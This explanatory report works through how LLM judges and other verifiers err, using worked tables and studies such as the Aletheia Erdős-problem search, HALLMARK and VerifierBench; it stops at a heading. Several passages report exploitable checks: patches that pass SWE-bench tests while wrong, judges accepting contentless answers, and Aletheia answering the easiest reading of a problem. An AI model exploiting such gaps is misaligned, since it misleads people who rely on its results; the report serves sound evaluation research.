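# What verification pass rates show when LLM judges and verifiers are weak

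## What a verifier decides and how its errors are counted

Large language models (LLMs) can write answers, proofs and programs much faster than people can read them, so developers and researchers leave much of the checking to software, often a second language model, which accepts or rejects each output. The *pass rate* is the share of outputs the checker accepts. It depends on the checker as well as on the work, although people often read it as a measure of quality, and it can be calculated even when the checker can hardly tell good work from bad.

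A *generator* is the model that produces the outputs, and a *candidate* is one output submitted for checking. A *verifier* is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, group verifiers by method. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. An execution-based checker runs the candidate, for example by testing a program or passing a formal proof to a proof checker. A model-based verifier, usually called an *LLM judge*, is a language model that reads the candidate and gives a verdict or a score. Many LLM judges have no answer key. The ones Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied in *Variation in Verification* received only the problem and the candidate, wrote out their reasoning and ended with a verdict such as "Correct" or "Incorrect".

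A candidate is *valid* if it is correct by the standard we care about, whatever the verifier decides. We have to choose that standard. As Gupta and Joshi point out, accepting a correct mathematical answer reached by wrong steps is an error if we want sound reasoning, but not if we want only the number. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors: the kernel's output must match a reference, the kernel must do the required computation itself instead of handing it to a forbidden library routine, and the reported running time must cover all the work. A kernel can break either of the last two rules and still pass every test of its output. For open-ended answers, researchers often treat human judgement as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does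 this, assuming that the human raters agree or have a rule for settling disagreements.

Verdicts have four main uses. The first is to score a system, and Lee and colleagues say it is common to report the fraction of responses that an LLM judges correct. The second is to filter responses, as Zhou and colleagues did when they drew 64 for each problem and kept those that the verifier accepted. The third is to choose a single answer. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways of doing this. *Best-of-N* draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score, while *rejection sampling* keeps drawing until a score reaches a set threshold. The fourth is to serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to be more likely to produce whatever earned a reward.

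One project can use LLM judges for all of these. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write mathematical proofs, using an LLM verifier's score as the reward. They compared the model with competing models by a majority vote over eight of the verifier's analyses of each proof. For the hardest problems, the model checked its own proofs. The search kept the 64 proofs with the best average scores, refined them, and stopped early if one passed all 64 of its checks. Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. A mistake that the judge makes regularly can enter at every stage before the expert grading.

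### Four outcomes and the rates they define

A candidate is either valid or invalid, and the verifier either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a generator submits 1,000 candidates, of which 200 are valid, and the verifier accepts 80% of the valid ones and 30% of the invalid ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Invalid | 240 | 560 | 800 |
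| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

All the basic quantities come from these counts.

| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | valid candidates ÷ all candidates | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| Pass rate | accepted candidates ÷ all candidates | 400 ÷ 1,000 = 40% |
| True acceptance rate (TPR), or sensitivity | accepted valid ÷ all valid | 160 ÷ 200 = 0.8 |
| False rejection rate (FNR) | rejected valid ÷ all valid | 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2 |
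| False acceptance rate (FPR) | accepted invalid ÷ all invalid | 240 ÷ 800 = 0.3 |
| True negative rate (TNR), or specificity | rejected invalid ÷ all invalid | 560 ÷ 800 = 0.7 |
| Precision | accepted valid ÷ all accepted | 160 ÷ 400 = 40% |
| Youden's index (J) | TPR − FPR | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

The pass rate here is double the true share of valid work, and 60% of accepted candidates are invalid. The pass rate and the precision are both 40% by coincidence. If the verifier accepted 20% of the invalid candidates instead of 30%, the pass rate would be 32% and the precision 50%.

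With *b* for the base rate, the same arithmetic in general form is:

pass rate = TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40

precision = (TPR × *b*) ÷ pass rate = 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 0.40

TPR and FPR each come from a single row of the table of counts, so adding more invalid candidates similar to the existing ones would leave both unchanged. Pass rate and precision combine the two rows, so they change with the base rate. Dorner and colleagues define TPR and FPR for a particular generator answering a particular question, and the same verifier can still have quite different rates on another model's candidates.

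W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 as a one-number summary of a diagnostic test. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR and an FPR of 1, and one that tosses a coin has 0.5 for both, so each has a J of 0. Their pass rates are 100% and about 50%, regardless of how many candidates are valid. A negative J means that the verifier accepts valid candidates less often than invalid ones. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that reversing such a verifier's verdicts could improve it. They also show that the difference a judge measures between two systems is the true difference multiplied by J.

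Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor substitute for J. The example verifier judges 160 valid and 560 invalid candidates correctly, for an accuracy of 72%. A verifier that rejected all 1,000 without reading them would reach 80%, because 800 are invalid. Collot and colleagues instead recommend *balanced accuracy*, the average of TPR and TNR. It equals (J + 1) ÷ 2, so it carries the same information as J, but a verifier that can't tell valid from invalid candidates scores 0.5. The example verifier scores 0.75, and the one that rejects everything scores 0.5.

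### Which verdict is "positive"

Here "positive" means accepted, so a false positive is an invalid candidate that the verifier accepts. Many papers reverse this, since one can also think of a verifier as a fault detector. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats rejection as the positive verdict. Its "hit rate" is the share of flawed recommendations that a judge rejects, which is the TNR above, and its "false-alarm rate" is the share of correct recommendations that the judge rejects, which is the FNR.

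*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) presents tests for the mathematical models that LLMs write from verbal descriptions of planning problems. The tests have a false-positive rate of zero by design, meaning that they never flag a faithful model, but they detected 56.1% of core formulation errors. A reader who takes "false positive" to mean a faulty model that passes would wrongly conclude that the tests let none through.

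Differences in denominators cause as much confusion. Li and colleagues audited six existing verifiers of GPU kernels and found that, depending on the verifier, 51.7% to 66.9% of the accepted kernels on which the audit reached a verdict were faulty. These figures are shares of the *accepted* kernels, so they are one minus precision, not FPRs. In the example of 1,000 candidates, one minus precision is 60% and the FPR is 30%. Zhou and colleagues use "pass rate" for the share of a generator's answers that are really correct. That is the base rate, which is 20% in the example, while the pass rate as this report uses the term is 40%. Before comparing two published error rates, it helps to check which candidates each denominator includes and which verdict each rate counts.

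### Leniency and discrimination

Most verifiers, including LLM judges, can give a score as well as a verdict. To turn a score into a verdict, the verifier accepts every candidate that scores at or above a threshold. Its error rates then depend on *leniency*, which is where the threshold sits, and *discrimination*, which is how far apart the scores of valid and invalid candidates lie. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, has long distinguished the two as "criterion" and "sensitivity".

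To see how much leniency alone can do, suppose that the scores of the valid candidates and those of the invalid ones each follow a bell curve of the same width. A TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.3 then imply that the two averages lie about 1.37 standard deviations apart. Keep that distance, and the same 1,000 candidates, and move only the threshold:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | J | Accepted (valid + invalid) | Pass rate | Precision |
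|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 107 + 80 | 19% | 57% |
| As in the example | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 160 + 240 | 40% | 40% |
| Lenient | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 183 + 400 | 58% | 31% |

The pass rate triples between the first row and the last, although the candidates are the same and the verifier is equally able to tell valid ones from invalid ones. At the strict threshold, the pass rate is close to the true 20%, but more than four in ten accepted candidates are still invalid. J also changes somewhat, because it is calculated separately for each threshold.

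In practice, a judge's threshold can shift for reasons unrelated to whether the output is correct. Chen and colleagues asked five LLM judges to audit restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error. They kept the recommendations and the evidence fixed, but varied how the evidence was labelled and how much detail each recommendation gave about how it had supposedly been checked. The judges still caught almost every planted error, but they rejected more of the correct recommendations when the accounts of checking were more detailed. The most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Its pass rate would have dropped sharply, and anyone who saw only the pass rate would have concluded that the recommendations had got worse.

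A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve displays every threshold at once, by plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. Take nine candidates. Four are valid, with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five are invalid, with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold one score at a time gives these points:

| Accept if score is at least | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | TPR | FPR | J |
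|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The curve rises from the lower left corner, where the verifier accepts nothing, to the upper right, where it accepts everything. If the scores were random, the curve would stay near the diagonal where TPR equals FPR. J is the height of a point above that diagonal. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that a judge that gives a confidence level with each verdict also produces a curve, because each level can serve as a threshold. If a judge only accepts or rejects, its results give a single point, which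 is enough to compute J but not to draw the whole curve.

The area under the curve, or AUROC, measures discrimination across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly drawn valid candidate scores higher than a randomly drawn invalid one, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as the chance of winning a bet. The usual formula, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) writes out, counts a tie as half a win. The nine candidates make 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The valid candidate scores higher in 16 and ties in one, so AUROC is 16.5 ÷ 20 = 0.825. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

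AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all nine scores would leave it at 0.825, but with a threshold fixed at 0.5 the verifier would go from accepting five candidates to accepting none. Because AUROC is unaffected by scale, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on it to assess the confidence that language models report in their own answers, which is often on the wrong scale even when it ranks the answers sensibly.

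### Two things called calibration

This literature uses "calibration" in two senses, sometimes in the same paper. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, uses a labelled "calibration split" of the data to adjust the combined votes of several judges into "calibrated" probabilities.

In one sense of calibration, scores are calibrated if they can be read as probabilities, so that 70% of all candidates with a score of 0.7 are valid. The common measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error*. Candidates are sorted into bins by score, and the error is the average gap between a bin's average score and its share of valid candidates, weighted by bin size. A verifier can have a low error and still do poorly at separating valid candidates from invalid ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case, a constant score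 equal to the overall share of correct answers. In the example of 1,000 candidates, a verifier that gave each one a score of 0.2 would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so its scores would not help in deciding which candidates to keep.

In the other sense, calibration means estimating a verifier's error rates. Researchers take a sample of candidates, obtain a trusted human label for each, and compare the labels with the verdicts. Lee and colleagues call the labelled sample a "calibration dataset", and Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, call it a "calibration set". "Labelled sample" is a less confusing name. The labels are necessary because researchers cannot tell from the verdicts alone how often a judge errs or in which direction, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) stresses.

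Collecting such a sample doesn't change the verifier's verdicts or its J. If researchers labelled a random 100 of the 1,000 candidates, they would expect to find about 20 valid ones, of which the verifier accepted 16, and about 80 invalid ones, of which it accepted 24. These counts recover the TPR of 0.8 and the FPR of 0.3. The TPR estimate would be based on those 20 valid candidates, so a different verdict on one of them would change it by five percentage points.

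## How rare valid candidates make most acceptances false

When a verifier accepts a candidate, the candidate becomes more likely to be valid, but how likely depends on how likely it was beforehand. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact figure. It is the precision formula from the previous section with the pass rate written out, and *b* is again the base rate:

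precision = (TPR × *b*) ÷ (TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*))

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of valid candidates for each invalid one. A base rate of 20% is one valid candidate to four invalid ones, or odds of 0.25. Dividing the valid acceptances by the invalid ones gives:

odds that an accepted candidate is valid = base-rate odds × (TPR ÷ FPR)

For the example verifier, TPR ÷ FPR is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.67. Acceptance therefore raises the odds that a candidate is valid from 0.25 to 0.67, which is two valid candidates for every three invalid ones, or a precision of 40%. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves the rule in this form and points out that a single check can't multiply the odds by more than TPR ÷ FPR, however the candidate was produced. If the ratio is 1 (J = 0), acceptance doesn't change the odds. Drawing new candidates until the verifier accepts one doesn't raise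 the precision, which limits what repeated sampling can achieve.

The multiplier stays at 2.67 while the starting odds can fall without limit. Here is the same verifier with 1,000 candidates at four base rates:

| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after | Accepted (valid + invalid) | Pass rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.67 | 400 + 150 | 55% | 73% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 160 + 240 | 40% | 40% |
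| 5% | 0.053 | 0.14 | 40 + 285 | 32.5% | 12% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.027 | 8 + 297 | 30.5% | 2.6% |

Between the last two rows, the share of valid work falls by a factor of five, but the pass rate falls by only two percentage points. The pass rate equals FPR + J × *b*, so with a J of 0.5, a one-point change in the base rate changes the pass rate by half a point, and 30% of candidates would pass even if none were valid. The two-point difference is also about the size of chance variation, since its standard error would be 2.1 points if each row's pass rate came from a batch of 1,000 candidates.

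Real judges can be about this weak. Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM verifier that wrongly accepted 33.6% of invalid answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of valid ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It was therefore about 2.5 times as likely to accept a valid answer as an invalid one, so at a base rate of 1% its precision would also be about 2.5%. This assumes the error rates stay the same as the base rate falls. In practice, valid candidates usually become rare because the problems get harder, which can also make a judge less accurate, so the table may overstate the verifier's precision.

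### Why false acceptances matter more than false rejections

Suppose the developers of the example verifier can either halve its FPR to 0.15 or raise its TPR to 1. At a base rate of 1%, halving the FPR raises precision from 2.6% to 5.1%, while raising the TPR to 1 increases it only to 3.3%. At a base rate of 5%, precision is 22% with the halved FPR and 15% with the perfect TPR.

Lowering a verifier's false positive rate (FPR) can improve precision, the share of accepted candidates that are valid, more than raising its true positive rate (TPR). The odds that an accepted candidate is valid are proportional to TPR ÷ FPR. Each halving of the FPR doubles these odds, while raising the TPR from 0.8 to its maximum of 1 multiplies them by only 1.25. When valid candidates are rare and precision is low, precision nearly equals these odds, so doubling the odds almost doubles precision. Even so, useful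 precision requires a very low FPR. At a base rate of 1%, TPR ÷ FPR must reach 99 for half of the accepted candidates to be valid. With a TPR of 0.8, the verifier can accept no more than about 0.8% of invalid candidates.

The same arithmetic applies when the rare thing is a fault. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested software that looks for made-up references in scientific papers, a task that conferences now partly automate. Here a "positive" is a flagged reference, and precision is the share of flags that are right. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references, but 54% of the references in their main test set were fabricated. Applying Bayes' rule to the rates they measured for three language models gives:

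| Model | Fabricated references flagged | Genuine references flagged | Precision in the test set | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 87% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 2.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro misses more than half of the fabricated references but still has the best precision, because it flags so few genuine ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 catches almost as many fabricated references as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at a realistic base rate about 38 of every 39 flags would be false accusations against authors. Its 61% precision on the test set gives little indication of this, and the same is true of precision measured on any balanced test set.

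### The cost in human reviews

If people check everything that a verifier accepts, precision translates directly into work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the average number of accepted candidates that experts must review for each valid one they find:

reviews per valid solution found = 1 + ((1 − *b*) × FPR) ÷ (*b* × TPR)

The 1 is the valid solution itself, and the rest is the number of invalid candidates accepted alongside it. The total is one divided by the precision. For the example verifier and the two possible improvements, it comes to:

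| Base rate | No verifier | Example verifier | TPR raised to 1 | FPR halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 20 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 100 | 38 | 31 | 20 |

A verifier can be a useful filter even when its approval is almost worthless as proof of quality. When only 1% of candidates are valid, an accepted candidate is almost certainly wrong, but the verifier still cuts the experts' work by more than 60%.

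The formula doesn't count the valid solutions that the verifier rejects. The strict threshold in the previous section, with a TPR of 0.53 and an FPR of 0.10, would also require only 20 reviews per valid solution at a base rate of 1%, but it would lose 47% of the valid solutions. In research, any one of those might be an important discovery. Nie and colleagues therefore propose a method that limits the false rejection rate, and they try to reject as many invalid candidates as possible within that limit.

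Their measurements show how much the base rate affects the number of expert reviews needed. One of their test sets has 94 solutions to research-level mathematics problems, 35 of them valid. They had the language model gpt-oss-120b judge each solution 16 times and rejected those with enough votes against them, setting the threshold to lose no more than 5% of the valid solutions. This removed only 36% of the invalid ones. At the test set's base rate of 37%, experts would need to review about two of the remaining solutions to find a valid one. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1%, they would need to review more than 60.

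### The Erdős problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually complete counts from a search of this kind. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a public website. A team led from Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. The team could not have graded 700 attempted solutions by hand, so they filtered them with Aletheia's own verifier, a language model that checks arguments written in ordinary mathematical prose. The verifier passed 212 responses.

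Mathematicians then graded these solutions. A first group, mostly working outside their specialities, quickly narrowed them to 27 promising ones, which specialists examined in detail.

| Outcome | Responses | Share of those graded |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the verifier | 212 | |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | |
| Graded | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
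| Technically correct and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

The other 50 technically correct responses solved problems that Erdős had not meant to ask. Some statements on the website contained copying errors or omissions that made them too easy. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings, and the team had not given Aletheia the website's conventions. The companion paper *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model tended to answer whichever reading was easiest, even when an expert would immediately see that it was not the intended one.

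In the version of their paper dated 5 February 2026, Feng and colleagues count only four of the 13 solutions as apparently new, and two of those solve only part of a problem. In four other cases, Aletheia found its own solution, but people later discovered an existing one. In the last five, it located a published answer. The count of new solutions was once as high as nine, and Feng and colleagues say every reduction came from finding earlier work, not mathematical errors. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives five new solutions and eight from the literature.

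The verifier passed a response for 30% of the 700 problems, but mathematicians found technically correct solutions for 9% and solutions to the intended problem for 1.9%. Treating the pass rate as a success rate would therefore overstate technically correct solutions by a factor of more than three and solutions to the intended problems by a factor of 16. The mathematicians had to review 212 responses to find 13 that solved the intended problem, or about 16 for each one.

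Aletheia did much better on easier problems. Feng and colleagues report that it returned solutions to 29 of 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, with 98.3% accuracy on those 29. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60%, with accuracy above 82% on the ones it answered. Precision fell from 98% to 82% to 31.5% as the problems got harder, the direction Bayes' rule predicts. This isn't a clean test of the rule, because the team used different versions of the underlying model and the verifier's error rates probably changed too.

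### What the Erdős counts can and cannot identify

The study measured precision by grading responses, of which 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% answered the intended question. Counting the 12 ambiguous responses as all wrong or all right gives a range of 30% to 35% for technical correctness and 6% to 12% for correctness on the intended question.

The published counts don't determine the TPR, because nobody graded the 488 problems for which the verifier approved no response. The TPR would be 100% if the verifier rejected no technically correct solutions, but 50% if it rejected 63, as many as it passed.

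These counts do put a lower limit on the false positive rate (FPR). Leaving out the ambiguous responses, 688 problems remain. The verifier passed technically correct solutions for 63 of them, so at most 625 ended without one. It passed flawed responses for 137 of those, so its FPR was at least 137 ÷ 625, or 22%. Under the stricter standard, which also requires a solution to answer the intended question, it wrongly passed 187 of at most 675, an FPR of at least 28%. Any valid solutions among the rejected responses would shrink the denominators and raise the FPRs.

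The counts don't even prove that the verifier did better than chance. If 154 of the 488 rejected problems had a technically correct candidate solution, TPR and FPR would both be 29% and J would be zero. By the stricter standard, 32 would be enough. Neither is likely, given how much Aletheia's checking helped on the easier problems, but ruling them out would require grading some of the rejections. If a random sample of 50 rejected problems included none with a technically correct candidate, it would be fairly safe to conclude that fewer than 6% of the 488 had one, and that the TPR was at least about 68%. By the stricter standard, the same result would give a lower bound of only about 30%, because there are only 13 known successes.

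These rates are also per problem, so they can't be compared directly with the per-candidate rates in the earlier tables. Aletheia writes a solution and revises it until the verifier approves or the attempts reach a set limit. Each revision gives the verifier another chance to approve an invalid draft. If it wrongly approved 5% of invalid drafts, independently each time, and the agent submitted up to five invalid drafts for a problem, the chance that it approved one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A verifier that is fairly strict with each draft could therefore produce the 22% seen here.

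The study's base rate is specific to when it was run. Feng and colleagues say that the model they used was already substantially weaker than the one they had in January 2026. In October 2026 OpenAI released over 700 proofs, which solved many of the Erdős problems that the research group Epoch AI uses as a benchmark. A stronger generator raises the base rate, and therefore the precision of an unchanged verifier. But solved problems are removed from the list, which leaves harder ones for the next search.

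### Changing what counts as valid

The precision of Aletheia's verifier fell from 31.5% to 6.5% under a stricter definition of "valid", although the responses and verdicts stayed the same. The stricter definition reclassifies some candidates from valid to invalid, which lowers the base rate and the precision but does not change the pass rate.

A verifier that caught every mathematical flaw would have removed the 137 flawed responses but still passed the other 63, of which only 13, or 21%, answered the intended question. In a Lean community (2026) discussion of the study, Joseph Myers writes that he expects that having AI systems translate their proofs into a machine-checkable language could help separate the 137 from the 63, but would help much less in deciding whether the results were interesting. Feng and colleagues argue that an expert must still judge whether a formally verified proof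 addresses the intended question.

Experts can disagree even about whether a solution is technically correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because an important step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without giving the details. They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published a different solution from another run.

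In software, code can pass automated tests and still not be good enough for a project to adopt. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and it counts a problem as solved if the AI's code passes a set of automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written code changes as if deciding whether to adopt them. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of those, so METR adjusted the AI results for how strict or inconsistent the reviewers were. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others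 broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the problem.

METR had the maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they found one problem for which the tests had rejected a valid change. The sample is small, but it supports METR's assumption that the tests' errors were mostly false acceptances. The choice of standard may also affect how fast AI appears to improve. Across models released from mid-2024 to late 2025, the score based on maintainers' decisions rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, though METR considers this evidence weak.

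Changing a definition can even reverse a comparison between verifiers. Kim and colleagues point out that conferences have not agreed on whether a real paper cited with an error, such as the wrong venue, counts as a fabricated reference. They combined a lookup tool they had built with a language model that investigates uncertain cases. The combination did better than the tool alone when references with such errors counted as fabricated, and worse when flagging them counted as a false accusation.

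## Measured error rates, and what makes discrimination fall

The example verifier accepts 30% of invalid candidates and rejects 20% of valid ones, on any problem and from any generator. Real verifiers are less even. Most err more in one direction than the other, and their error rates change with the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the generator. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifiers that supply rewards for training, and concluded that the direction of the errors depends on what a verifier checks and who built it. Three of the verifiers they list, with J calculated from their error rates, show how much the balance can vary:

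| Verifier | Tested on | Valid rejected (FNR) | Invalid accepted (FPR) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| LLM verifier | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | Correct answers and deliberately corrupted ones | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

The LLM verifier and AceMath-7B-RM have a similar J, but the LLM verifier errs mostly by passing invalid candidates and AceMath-7B-RM by rejecting valid ones. If half of the candidates were valid, the LLM verifier would pass 59% of them all, with a precision of 71%, and AceMath-7B-RM would pass 31%, with a precision of 97%.

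### Answer checkers, test suites and proof checkers

Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". In the studies that Gupta and Joshi cite, at least 99% of the mathematical answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most of these correct responses differed from the key only in language, formatting or notation.

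A checker's settings can affect the pass rate more than the quality of the answers does. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xin, who rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms and submitted them to four configurations of widely used checkers. The least tolerant configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewritten answers, and the most tolerant accepted 95.2%. Xin also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

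Test suites usually err by accepting faulty programs, because a fault goes undetected if no test exposes it. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 29%. The original tests of MBPP, a similar benchmark, passed 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set also made errors. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an attacker who could keep revising found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. Ordinary generators may exploit the same gaps less often than a deliberate attacker does.

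A proof checker such as Lean is extremely reliable at checking whether a proof establishes a formal statement. But a person or a model first has to translate the problem into that statement, and Lean can't check whether the translation matches what the author meant. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, for example, any conclusion follows from them, so a correct proof reveals nothing about the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five theorem-proving benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, which reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proved. The findings included vacuous statements, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which deflate them. In another study, a model translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and the precision was 84.5%, meaning about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong.

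### Verifiers written by language models

Test suites written by language models tend to reject correct solutions, whereas those written by people are more likely to accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an attempt to repair weak test suites in which 61.9% of the model-written tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, studied this on a larger scale. They gave 19 models the instructions for a task and access to its environment, and asked each model to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The 222 tasks covered calls to software tools, actions in simulated environments such as a bank's customer service system, and repairs to real code. Yin and colleagues then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included unusual but valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate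 attempts to cheat.

All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The average TPR ranged from 21.1% to 70.2% and the average FPR from 3.7% to 20.8%. GPT-6-astra did best, with a TPR of 67.4% and an FPR of 5.4%, for a J of 0.62. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.54 in the same software and 0.66 in Anthropic's own coding tool. The TPR varied by task, averaging 79.2% for tool calls, 40.2% for code repairs and 27.7% for actions in simulated environments.

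Many of the programs behind these averages rejected every test case for their task, valid or not. Yin and colleagues call these *all-reject* verifiers. In the detailed records for nine models, they caused 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, depending on the settings, and caused 93.3% to 95.5% of the false rejections. If every task counts equally, these figures imply that the remaining verifiers wrongly rejected only about 3% of valid solutions. An average TPR of around 67% can therefore come from a mixture of good verifiers and useless ones, with hardly any performing at that level.

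In one task, the agent had to handle a customer's request to close a credit card. GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier that listed the permitted operations but omitted a harmless query that the task allowed. All nine valid test solutions used the query, so the verifier rejected them all. The model had first tried to test the verifier on its own sample solution, but that solution didn't use the query, and the test failed because the model had no program runs left. In a close reading of 16 faulty verifiers, Yin and colleagues found that eight had never accepted a complete solution before the models submitted them. The models had tested the other eight only on solutions that shared the verifier's mistaken assumption. Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high made little difference, changing J by about 0.01 in either direction.

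Running each verifier on one solution known to be valid would catch nearly all of the all-reject verifiers. Without that check, a pass rate of zero on a task could mean every candidate failed or the verifier was broken. Rarely accepting attacks is also poor evidence that a verifier is good. On the tasks in simulated environments, the verifiers that GPT-5.6-sol wrote accepted none of the attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

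Yin and colleagues judged the verifiers by their agreement with existing verifiers, which they screened first. The screening excluded 45 of the original 267 tasks, including all 37 from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. In 35 of those, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes, which is another way a human-built test suite can accept solutions it should reject.

### LLM judges

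LLM judges mostly lean towards accepting. The LLM verifier in the table above does, as does a weak judge cited by Gupta and Joshi that graded answers against a *rubric*, a list of criteria. Measured against a panel of stronger models, this judge made 10.3% false acceptances and 6.8% false rejections on medical answers, and 19.8% and 4.4% on science answers. AceMath-7B-RM is an exception, but it is a specialised scoring model, not a general language model asked for a verdict.

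Some judges accepted responses with no content. In a study by Zhao and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, the "answers" were single symbols, such as a colon, or stock openings such as "Thought Process:". The average false positive rate on these was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, but 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. All four models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the differences between them are a reason to measure each judge separately. Gupta and Joshi also report that larger judges did not reliably make fewer of these errors.

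### Harder problems and stronger generators

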